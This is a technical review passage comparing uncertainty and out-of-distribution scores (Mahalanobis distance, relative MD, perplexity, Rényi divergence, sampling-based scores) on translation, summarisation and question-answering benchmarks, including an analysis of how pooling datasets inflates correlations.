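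| Test set | Perplexity | MD, output | RMD, input | Trained classifier, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.609 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.496 | 0.733 | 0.866 | 0.904 |
| News discussions, test set | 0.494 | 0.739 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.838 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
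| IT | 0.343 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.794 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

Perplexity is below chance on six of the nine sets. The paper reports that input scores work better than output scores here, the reverse of the result for summarisation. This is true of RMD, where the input version does better on eight sets by small margins, but with plain MD the output version does better on eight sets. Whether the input or the output is the better place to measure distance therefore depends on the formula as well as the task.

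On legal texts no score gets above 0.511. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the wording, since 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal set also occur in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training domain and 31% to 41% for the other test sets. RMD's 0.389 means that legal sentences tended to look more typical of the training data than the held-out sentences did, which may be accurate.

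RMD also depends on its background set, but only moderately. When Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4, the AUROC of input RMD fell from 0.389 to 0.269 on legal texts and changed by at most 0.05 on the others.

### More tasks and more kinds of shift

*Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader comparison using the encoder-decoder models mBART for translation, BART for summarisation and T5 for question answering. The unfamiliar inputs included texts from other domains, texts in other languages, and familiar texts with their tokens shuffled. The comparison covered MD and robust density estimation (RDE), but not RMD.

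Their likelihood baseline is called MSP, but it divides the log-probability by output length. It equals one minus the reciprocal of perplexity and gives the same ranking, so the table below lists it as perplexity. They also tested BLEUVar, a sampling-based score that generates several outputs with dropout on and compares every pair by word overlap. They cite semantic entropy but did not test it.

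| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Perplexity | BLEUVar | MD, input | RDE, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Shuffled tokens | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| | French sentences | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| | Audiobook transcripts | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| | Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| English–Russian translation | Shuffled tokens | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
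| | French sentences | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| | Audiobook transcripts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| | Reddit comments | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| BBC summaries | Emails | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Movie-review summaries | Emails | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple English questions | Russian questions | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The French sentences are a clearer example of confident failure than the CNN articles. The English–German model often copied a French sentence unchanged, and copying is highly predictable. On a scale from 0 to 1, one such sentence had a perplexity-based uncertainty of 0.05 and a rescaled MD of 0.97.

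Some ensembles did even worse. When Vazhentsev and colleagues gave T5 questions in Russian, the entropy of one ensemble had an AUROC of 0.02, so it nearly always ranked the Russian questions as more familiar than the in-domain inputs. They suggest that the network defaults to frequent tokens when it can't interpret the input. Reversing the sign of the score would produce an excellent detector, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

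On the English–Russian data, by contrast, perplexity beats input MD on three of the four sets. MD trails by 0.14 on French sentences, which is more than the "slightly lower performance" described in the paper. RDE scores 1.00 on the audiobook transcripts, where MD scores 0.86. But with BBC summaries as the familiar data and movie reviews as the unfamiliar data, RDE scores 0.58 and MD scores 0.87. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like therefore couldn't tell whether RDE or MD would work better.

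How a method combines many token vectors into one also affects detection. For the English–Russian model and the audiobook transcripts, averaging the last layer's hidden states gave MD an AUROC of 0.86. When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged over all layers and then took the maximum over tokens, the AUROC fell to 0.13.

Some of these shifts are probably easier to detect than the differences users will produce. The audiobook transcripts are in capital letters, and shuffling makes sentences ungrammatical. The summarisation inputs also differ in length, averaging 973 tokens for movie reviews, 455 for BBC articles and 166 for emails. A score could therefore reach a perfect AUROC between such datasets without responding to subject matter.

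### Does a single Gaussian fit text?

MD assumes that the reference embeddings form a single cluster around their mean. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that text embeddings form several. They plotted the encoder states of translation models along the main directions of variation and found separate clusters.

For example, suppose the reference texts form two equal clusters in one dimension, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A typical text at 3 has an MD of 9/10 = 0.9, while a text at 0, where there are hardly any reference texts, has an MD of 0, the lowest possible value.

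Darrin and colleagues propose to leave the hidden states aside and use the probabilities that the model assigns to its whole vocabulary at each step. Their simplest score measures how far each of these distributions $p_l$ lies from the uniform distribution $u$ and averages over the output:

$$a(x)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_\alpha(p_l\,\|\,u),\qquad D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{i=1}^{V}\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{q_i^{\alpha-1}}$$

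$D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, and the parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight unlikely tokens receive. The divergence is 0 for a uniform distribution and $\log V$ when the model is certain of the next token. The paper calls the score an average uncertainty, although by this formula it rises with certainty. Flagging inputs on which the model is certain might make sense for closely related languages, since a Spanish–English model often copied Catalan sentences word for word.

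A second version averages the distributions across each output and finds the reference text whose average is closest to that of the new text. Because it compares the new text with its nearest neighbour rather than with a centre, it still works when the reference texts form several clusters.

Darrin and colleagues tested both versions on language and domain shifts in translation, and on a chatbot that they confronted with unfamiliar types of conversation. The AUROCs are averages over several datasets:

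| Score | Language shift | Domain shift | Dialogue shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MD | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Rényi divergence, no reference texts | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rényi divergence, with reference texts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In each of the three settings, at least one Rényi score beats MD, but no single version wins in all three. Despite its poor fit to the clusters, MD beats sequence likelihood in every setting. The comparison doesn't include RMD, which might have narrowed the gap. Dropping the Gaussian doesn't always help either. In the appendix of Ren and colleagues' paper, the distance to the 1,000th nearest training article beat MD on CNN/DailyMail inputs by 0.887 to 0.651 but did worse than MD on the other four datasets.

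Darrin and colleagues also tested how removing inputs with a detector affects translation quality. They set each threshold to discard about a fifth of the familiar sentences. Under domain shift, MD removed 62.7% of the unfamiliar sentences, but it discarded good and bad translations alike, so the average BLEU (a word-overlap metric for translations) of the rest barely changed, from 43.3 to 43.1. Likelihood removed only 24.2% of the unfamiliar sentences, but the rest averaged 47.5.

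### A rerun of the 2022 experiment

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 comparison with newly trained models, leaving out ForumSum, which has since been retracted. In summarisation, perplexity again fell below chance on CNN/DailyMail, at 0.417, but output MD reached only 0.627 there, compared with 0.944 in the original. One difference is that the rerun seems to fit the output Gaussian to model-generated summaries, while the 2022 study used human-written ones. If the model sometimes writes stock sentences for BBC articles too, they would count as normal in the rerun. On the other three datasets, output MD scored between 0.87 and 0.97, well ahead of perplexity.

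The translation results changed more. On the eight test sets common to both studies, perplexity's average result rose from 0.46 in 2022 to 0.72 in the rerun, while output MD's fell from 0.75 to 0.71. Hofmann and colleagues attribute perplexity's success to the task, because a source sentence allows few good translations but an article allows many good summaries. This can't be the whole explanation, since perplexity did badly on the same task in 2022. The newer model also trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 2 million for the older one, but neither study isolates the effect of training length.

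The method that Hofmann and colleagues propose addresses a weakness of averaging. In their toy example, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so MD can't separate them. AP-OOD instead learns a set of directions $w_j$ and computes a separate weighted average of the token vectors $z_s$ for each:

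$$\bar z_j=\sum_s a_{js}z_s,\qquad a_{js}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w_j^{\top}z_s)}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\beta\,w_j^{\top}z_{s'})}$$

AP-OOD gives more weight to tokens that point along $w_j$, so a few unusual tokens can affect the result. The score adds up the squared differences between the new text and the reference data along these directions. With $\beta=0$ all tokens weigh the same, and with as many directions as dimensions the distance reduces to MD. On CNN/DailyMail inputs, AP-OOD scored 0.975 and MD scored 0.690. On translation inputs the gain was smaller, from an average of 0.71 to 0.75.

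### Decoder-only models

An unfamiliar domain is harder to define for a model trained on much of the web. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data are often secret and very broad, and that training in several phases makes it less clear which distribution should count as familiar.

Results on small or older models are mixed. Darrin and colleagues used BLOOMZ, an instruction-following model not deliberately trained on German, to translate sentences into English. MD separated German from the familiar languages with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for likelihood and 0.71 for their reference-based Rényi score.

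A distance can also perform worse than chance. Saghir (2026) found this with Qwen3-0.6B in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, where the familiar inputs were ordinary messages and the unfamiliar ones were toxic, hateful or spam messages. Saghir described each message by nine features of how the model's internal representations of it change from layer to layer, and used the square root of the MD as the score. On held-out data with hateful tweets as the unfamiliar class, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained useful information.

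The reason lies in how tightly the unfamiliar texts cluster. For any group $G$ of texts with mean $\nu_G$ and covariance $C_G$, the average MD splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_G[\mathrm{MD}]=(\nu_G-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu_G-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C_G)$$

The first part is the distance of the group's centre from the reference mean, and the second is the spread within the group. Suppose a single feature has reference mean 0 and variance 1. Familiar texts then have an average MD of 0 + 1 = 1. If hateful texts have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, their average is 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5, so they look more normal even though their centre is farther away. When Saghir artificially increased the spread of the hateful texts to match that of the familiar ones, the AUROC rose to 0.545. Spam had a larger spread than the familiar texts, and the same adjustment lowered its AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636.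 The adjustment requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar, so it can explain the failure but can't fix a detector in use.

Saghir also checked how much of the apparent success came from text length. Another score, based partly on how spread out the token representations are, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 among messages of similar length. The layer-based distance barely changed on the same task, from 0.828 to 0.848, so length inflates some scores much more than others.

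## Which score best predicts quality when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed?

When familiar and unfamiliar articles are mixed, relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) predicts human ratings of summaries better than perplexity does. Perplexity is the better predictor in translation, and a simple combination of the two beats either one in both tasks. These results come from the selective-generation experiments of Ren and colleagues (2022), which reused the models and datasets from their detection experiments to test how well the scores predict output quality. Most of RMD's lead on summaries comes from distinguishing the datasets, so that lead would disappear in a system whose inputs nearly all come from one familiar source.

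### Human ratings of summaries

Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets for informativeness, faithfulness to the article and fluency. The average ratings, where 1 is the best possible, were 0.698 for BBC articles, 0.624 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.450 for Reddit stories and 0.376 for the SAMSum dialogues. The table gives Kendall's correlation between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that higher is better. "All" is the correlation over all 400 summaries.

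| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| RMD, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| MD, output | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| RMD, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| NLI | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Percentile sum, perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
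| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity works best on the familiar BBC articles and gets weaker as the inputs become less familiar. Output RMD does the reverse. It barely predicts the quality of BBC summaries but clearly beats perplexity on Reddit stories and dialogues. The individual figures are imprecise, since two unrelated rankings of 100 outputs would have a correlation between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of samples.

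The NLI baseline uses a separate model to estimate whether the article entails the summary. It is the best single score on the BBC, CNN/DailyMail and Reddit summaries, and it practically ties with output RMD on the pooled set. Output RMD's main advantage over NLI is therefore that it doesn't need a second model.

Output RMD also did best when the scores were used for abstention. At almost every abstention rate, the summaries kept using output RMD had higher ratings than those kept using perplexity or NLI. The areas under the curves are 0.474 for output RMD, 0.469 for NLI and 0.458 for perplexity. All three are below 0.537, the average rating of the pool and the area that random withholding would give over a full curve, presumably because the curves stop short of 100% abstention. The areas are therefore only useful for comparing the scores with each other. When Ren and colleagues graded the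 summaries with ROUGE-1 instead, output RMD and perplexity tied at 0.221.

### Translation and the crossover at 65%

For translation, the pool contained 1,000 sentence pairs from each of ten sets, one held out from the training domain and the nine used for detection. BLEURT measured output quality. The two outside baselines were reference-free COMET and Prism, which uses the perplexity of a separate translation model covering 39 languages.

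| Score | Training domain | All |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| RMD, input | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| RMD, output | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| COMET | 0.184 | 0.336 |
| Prism | 0.184 | 0.301 |
| Percentile sum, perplexity and input RMD | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Linear regression | 0.318 | 0.352 |

For translation, perplexity beats RMD both in the training domain and on the pool. Perplexity predicts quality less well on unfamiliar text, but its correlations are still about 0.22 on the medical, Koran, IT and subtitle sets, whereas on dialogues its correlation is close to zero. COMET and Prism trail perplexity in the training domain but beat it on the pool. COMET's result may be slightly inflated because BLEURT, which graded the translations, was also trained on people's ratings of translations.

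Withholding outputs by perplexity leaves better translations until the system has withheld about 65% of its outputs, after which withholding by RMD leaves better ones. Ren and colleagues attribute this to RMD being better at withholding moderately distant inputs and perplexity being better at withholding near ones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the abstention curves, because RMD withholds the most distant sentences first, at the low abstention rates where perplexity does better.

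The legal texts are a more likely explanation. They have the highest average BLEURT of the ten sets, 0.781, and low RMDs. When a system keeps only a third of its outputs, a score that favors the legal sentences does well even if it can't rank them against one another. At low abstention rates, perplexity is better because the task is to find the worst translations across all ten sets. Few translation services could withhold two thirds of their output, so perplexity's advantage at low abstention rates matters more in practice.

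### Two ways to combine the scores

Perplexity and RMD have different units, so adding the raw values would make little sense. The simpler of the two combinations replaces each value by its percentile rank among the $N$ outputs and adds the ranks:

$$\mathrm{PR}(s)=100\cdot\frac{\operatorname{rank}(s)}{N},\qquad \mathrm{PR_{sum}}=\mathrm{PR}(\text{perplexity})+\mathrm{PR}(\mathrm{RMD})$$

An output at the 30th percentile of perplexity and the 80th percentile of RMD gets a combined score of 110, the sum of the two percentiles. The method needs no graded examples, but a live system would have to store earlier scores so that it could rank each new output against them.

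The other combination is a linear regression on perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. Ren and colleagues fitted it on a random tenth of the data, with ROUGE-1 or BLEURT as the target. On pooled summaries, the regression reaches 0.422, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone. On pooled translations, the percentile sum reaches 0.361, slightly higher than the regression, compared with 0.286 for perplexity alone. Both combinations also beat the best outside baseline in each task.

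The regression may have been fitted on examples from the same unfamiliar domains it was tested on, since a random tenth of a mixed pool would contain examples from every dataset. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) describes a stricter design, in which a small classifier is trained on familiar questions plus one unfamiliar source, then tested on a mixture that includes a different unfamiliar source. The percentile sum avoids the problem because it requires no fitting. It does nearly as well as the regression, so the gain doesn't depend on fitting to the test domains.

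On CNN/DailyMail, the percentile sum has a correlation of 0.350, about twice that of either component score alone. In the paper's examples, two of the three CNN/DailyMail summaries with the highest combined uncertainty were the stock sentence about copyrighted images, and both received the lowest possible rating. The three with the lowest combined uncertainty all had ratings of 0.8.

As the abstention rate rises, the percentile sum first removes the Reddit stories and dialogues, and it removes almost none of the BBC and CNN/DailyMail summaries until about 30% of the pool is gone. A score could produce this pattern even if it depended only on the source of the article and not on the quality of each summary.

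### How pooling can produce a correlation

Suppose a system summarises four news articles and four chats, and every news summary is better than every chat summary. Score C separates news from chats, but its ordering within each group is unrelated to quality. Score D ranks the summaries within each group correctly by quality but gives both groups the same range of values.

| Output | Grade | Score C | Score D |
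|---|---|---|---|
| News 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| News 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| News 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| News 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Chat 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Chat 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Chat 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Chat 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Score C orders three pairs of news summaries correctly and three incorrectly, so its correlation within that group is zero. The same is true for the chat summaries. But the eight outputs form 28 pairs, and 16 of these pair a news summary with a chat summary. Score C orders all 16 correctly, so its pooled correlation is 16/28 = 0.57. Score D orders all 12 within-group pairs correctly but only half of the 16 mixed pairs, so its pooled correlation is lower, at 12/28 = 0.43.

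The mix of inputs can change which score works better in practice. If the system uses score C to withhold half of the eight outputs, the four news summaries remain, with an average grade of 7.5. If it uses score D, two outputs from each group remain, with an average of 6.0. But if users stop sending chats, score D becomes the better choice, because withholding half of the news summaries raises their average from 7.5 to 8.5 under score D and leaves it unchanged under score C.

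In general, the pooled correlation is a weighted average. For $k$ datasets with $n$ outputs each and no tied grades,

$$\tau_{\text{pooled}}=w\,\bar\tau_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,\tau_{\text{between}},\qquad w=\frac{n-1}{kn-1}$$

Here $\bar\tau_{\text{within}}$ is the average correlation inside the datasets, and $\tau_{\text{between}}$ counts only pairs from different datasets. The weight $w$ is close to $1/k$, so ranking within datasets counts for less with each dataset added to the pool. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that AUROC behaves in a similar way. When wrong answers come in two kinds, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. A detector's overall AUROC can therefore change between models even if its AUROC for each kind of error stays the same.

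Researchers who evaluate translation metrics have met the same problem. The metrics competition at WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, measures how well automatic grades agree with human ones. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes a single correlation over all translations from the competition's usual method, which was to compute a correlation for each source sentence and average the results. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) explains that the organisers of the 2024 competition included "sentinel" metrics, which use only the source text or only the reference. These give every translation of a sentence the same score, so a sound evaluation should rank them low.

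### How much of RMD's result does pooling explain?

Input RMD's correlations with quality average only 0.033 within the four summary datasets, and three of the four are practically zero. When the datasets are pooled, its correlation is 0.336, higher than perplexity's 0.300. Recognising the type of article is evidently enough to beat perplexity on this pool.

The formula gives the same breakdown for the other scores. Pairs within a dataset make up 25% of the total when there are four datasets of 100 summaries each, but only 10% when there are ten sets of 1,000 translations each.

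| Task and score | Average within datasets | Between datasets | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: perplexity | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Summaries: RMD, input | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Summaries: RMD, output | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Summaries: percentile sum with output RMD | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Translation: perplexity | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Translation: RMD, input | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Translation: percentile sum with input RMD | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

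The between-dataset values for summaries are approximate because human ratings have few levels, so many pairs are tied. Ties are probably more common within a dataset than across datasets. If so, within-dataset pairs have even less weight than the formula assumes.

By this calculation, pairs from different datasets account for nearly nine tenths of output RMD's pooled lead over perplexity on summaries. The rest comes from better ranking within the Reddit stories and dialogues, possibly because the model fails on these inputs to varying degrees and its worst outputs look least like BBC summaries. Most of its summaries of BBC articles are reasonable, so distance has few failures to detect there.

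In translation, perplexity is informative about which sentences within a dataset the model translated badly. The percentile sum ranks outputs within datasets no better than perplexity does, and does worse on the Koran and IT texts, so its entire pooled gain comes from comparisons between datasets. RMD helps there because, as the detection results show, it is informative about which kinds of text the model translates badly. When the ten test sets are ordered by how well input RMD separates them from the held-out sentences, 39 of the 45 pairs of sets are in the same order as their average BLEURT. With perplexity, only 22 are, about what chance would give.

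The value of the combination therefore depends on the mix of inputs. Only a quarter of the articles in the summary pool and a tenth of the sentences in the translation pool were familiar. Suppose instead that 95% of a system's articles came from the BBC. About 90% of all pairs would then consist of two BBC summaries, and on such pairs perplexity has a correlation of 0.256 with quality, compared with 0.053 for output RMD. Even if RMD ordered every remaining pair correctly and perplexity ordered them at random, perplexity would have the higher overall correlation, at about 0.23 compared with 0.15.

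### Other tests with mixed inputs

Hardly any studies since 2022 have tested both density scores and sampling-based scores on a pooled set of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Most of the evidence on such mixtures comes from studies that leave out one of the two types of score.

Darrin and colleagues tested likelihood and the plain Mahalanobis distance (MD) on translations of mixed familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their results show how much the benefit of a density score depends on the gap in translation quality between the two kinds of input. The table gives average BLEU before and after removing the inputs each score flagged.

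| | Language shift | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs, unfiltered | 60.5 | 46.9 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, unfiltered | 18.3 | 43.3 |
| All inputs, unfiltered | 50.1 | 46.2 |
| All inputs, filtered by MD | 55.3 | 45.4 |
| All inputs, filtered by likelihood | 59.7 | 50.9 |

Filtering by MD raised the average by 5.2 points when the unfamiliar sentences were in another language, which the model translated very badly. It lowered the average when they came from another domain, which the model translated almost as well as familiar sentences. In that case, removing every unfamiliar sentence and nothing else would have raised the average by only 0.7 points. Filtering by likelihood raised it by 4.7 points because it also removed bad translations of familiar sentences.

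The pooling effect is faint in this study. With COMET as the grader, MD's correlation with quality is 0.06 on the pool but practically zero within the familiar and unfamiliar groups. Likelihood's correlation is 0.44 on the pool, 0.44 on familiar sentences and 0.23 on unfamiliar ones. The study did not test RMD. On the pooled translations of Ren and colleagues, RMD did much better than MD, and input MD had a correlation of only 0.007.

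*Wat zei je?* (Xiao, Gomez and Gal, 2020) contains the clearest test of sampling-based scores on mixed inputs. It tested a German–English translation model on 3,000 German and 3,000 Dutch sentences. On this mixture, the dropout-based score BLEUVar beat two likelihood scores by a large margin, and the half of the outputs with the lowest BLEUVar had nearly the same quality curve as the German sentences alone. On German sentences alone, with a large training set, the three scores performed about equally well.

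This pattern resembles the one for RMD, and pooling probably explains part of it too. Even the shortest Dutch sentences had a higher average BLEUVar than the longest German ones, so the score separated the languages almost completely. But Xiao and colleagues also found BLEUVar better on the Dutch sentences alone. However, BLEUVar selects its own output, the sampled translation that agrees most with the others, so the methods were not compared on identical texts.

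BLEUVar worked because the model produced different nonsense each time it processed Dutch input. It loses this advantage when a model fails the same way each time, as the English–German model did when it copied French sentences. MD detected that failure, but BLEUVar did not. Neither family should therefore be expected to predict quality best on every mixture.

*Shifts* (2021) also provides a translation benchmark that mixes familiar and shifted inputs. A single model averages 29.5 BLEU on the familiar inputs and 21.0 on the shifted ones. The baselines use likelihood averaged over five candidate translations, from either one model or an ensemble. The ensemble does better throughout, but no baseline uses a density score or semantic entropy.

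*Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (Wang, Moktar and colleagues, 2025) evaluates all three families of scores, but on familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. It uses Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023. The unfamiliar questions come from ALCUNA, a dataset about invented entities that cannot have been in the training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that density scores suit these questions better than likelihood scores do. This holds when another language model, Gemma, grades the answers. The density score MD then has the highest prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of the twelve scores, 0.414, compared with 0.313 for semantic entropy and −0.103 for perplexity.

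When people graded a sample of the answers, the order reversed. Perplexity reached 0.658 and semantic entropy 0.647, while MD fell to 0.334, ahead of only one other score. The human grades are the better guide here, since Wang and colleagues justified their use of Gemma by its agreement with human grades. Density scores therefore seem to have no advantage over the other families on questions about invented entities. This fits the results on summaries and translations, because a question about an invented animal looks much like a question about a real one, and the pool contains no easily recognised group of bad outputs that a distance score could filter out.

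## Which score best finds bad answers within one task?

Within a single task, likelihood and sampling-based scores find bad answers much better than density scores. Two benchmarks built on the LM-Polygraph software tested all three families, and in both, density scores did little better on average than random rejection. The main exception is school mathematics. The reference texts in these benchmarks come from the same dataset as the test inputs, so a density score has to separate good answers from bad ones among inputs of the same kind, and being able to distinguish news from chats doesn't help.

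### The 2023 study

*LM-Polygraph* used two open models with seven billion parameters each, Vicuna and LLaMA-2. The six datasets were XSum and AESLC (email subject lines) for summarisation, CoQA and bAbI (short artificial stories with one-word answers) for question answering, and German–English and French–English translation. The density scores were fitted to 1,000 random training examples per dataset, and the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) used texts from C4 as its background. Ren and colleagues had fitted their Gaussians to at least ten times as many examples.

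The table averages the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) over the six datasets, with ROUGE-L as the quality metric. Eccentricity is a sampling-based score that maps the sampled answers to points according to their similarity and measures how widely the points scatter. HUQ-MD combines a likelihood score with the Mahalanobis distance (MD).

| Score | Vicuna | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability (MSP) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
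| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Eccentricity (entailment) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| MD | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| RMD | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Robust density estimation (RDE) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.24 | 0.21 |

For both models, MSP has the highest average of all the scores tested. The small positive averages of MD and RDE come from bAbI, where their PRRs are between 0.29 and 0.36, compared with between −0.14 and 0.07 on the other five datasets. Even the bAbI result is weak evidence, because the test set has only 200 questions and MD's PRR for LLaMA-2 drops from 0.31 to −0.30 when answer quality is measured with BERTScore. RMD's PRR on bAbI is −0.25 for both models.

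Semantic entropy did no better than MSP here, although it needs several extra outputs per prompt. The formula in the paper's appendix may be part of the reason, because it averages the probabilities of the answers in a group, whereas the usual definition adds them. If a model words the same answer in four ways, each with probability 0.2, the group should have a probability of 0.8. Averaging gives only 0.2, so answers with the same meaning but different wording don't raise the group's probability.

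### The larger benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues extended the comparison in a 2025 paper in the journal TACL. They used Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, both base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to follow instructions. They tested question answering on CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K, summarisation on XSum, and translation on French–English and German–English sentences from WMT.

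The tests used at most 2,000 examples per dataset, except for MMLU, which was limited to 100 questions per subject. Another 1,000 training examples per dataset were reserved for methods that need fitting. The prompts included five solved examples for TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K, and none for summaries and translations.

The table gives the mean PRR up to a rejection rate of 50%. The means for summarisation and translation cover six values, because each of the three datasets has two quality metrics.

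| Score | Questions, Mistral | Questions, Stable LM | Summaries and translations, Mistral | Summaries and translations, Stable LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
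| Degree matrix (entailment) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| MD | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| RMD | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| RDE | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

On questions, MSP achieves nearly half the possible gain over random rejection with Mistral, and no sampling-based score has a higher mean with either model. On summaries and translations, the three sampling-based scores in the table do best. The density scores are close to zero in almost every case, and the best of them, RDE on questions, has less than a third of MSP's PRR. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these results "notably low" and measures distances token by token instead.

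Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is a likelihood score designed to ignore uncertainty about wording. For each token, an entailment model checks whether replacing it with each of the most probable alternatives would preserve the claim's meaning, contradict it or do neither. The token's value is the total probability of the alternatives that preserve the meaning, divided by the total probability of those that preserve or contradict it.

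Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in "1932", with probability 0.5 on "1932", 0.3 on "1933" and 0.2 on "early". CCP ignores "early" because it does not contradict the claim, so the token's value is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. CCP then multiplies the values of all tokens and subtracts the product from one.

CCP also did best in a separate test on individual claims in generated biographies. For English text from an instruction-tuned Mistral model, it separated unsupported claims from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for MSP. The test didn't include any density or sampling-based scores.

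### Where sampling helps on questions

The means hide large differences between datasets. In the next table, the first number in each cell is for Mistral and the second for Stable LM.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.35 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
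| SAR | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.40 |
| Degree matrix | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.34 / 0.27 |
| MD | −0.04 / −0.03 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.04 / −0.02 | 0.38 / 0.29 |
| RMD | −0.05 / 0.00 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.11 / −0.13 | 0.39 / 0.29 |
| RDE | 0.03 / −0.02 | −0.04 / −0.04 | 0.23 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.30 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.48 / 0.50 |

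The degree matrix score beats MSP on CoQA and TriviaQA, where the model answers in its own words. The margin is small for Mistral (0.02 and 0.04) and larger for Stable LM (0.09 and 0.07). Semantic entropy, another sampling-based score, does worse than MSP on both datasets with both models.

On MMLU the order reverses, and MSP leads the degree matrix score by 0.06 for Mistral and 0.17 for Stable LM. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to the format, since a model choosing among a few options gives very short answers, which leave little diversity to measure.

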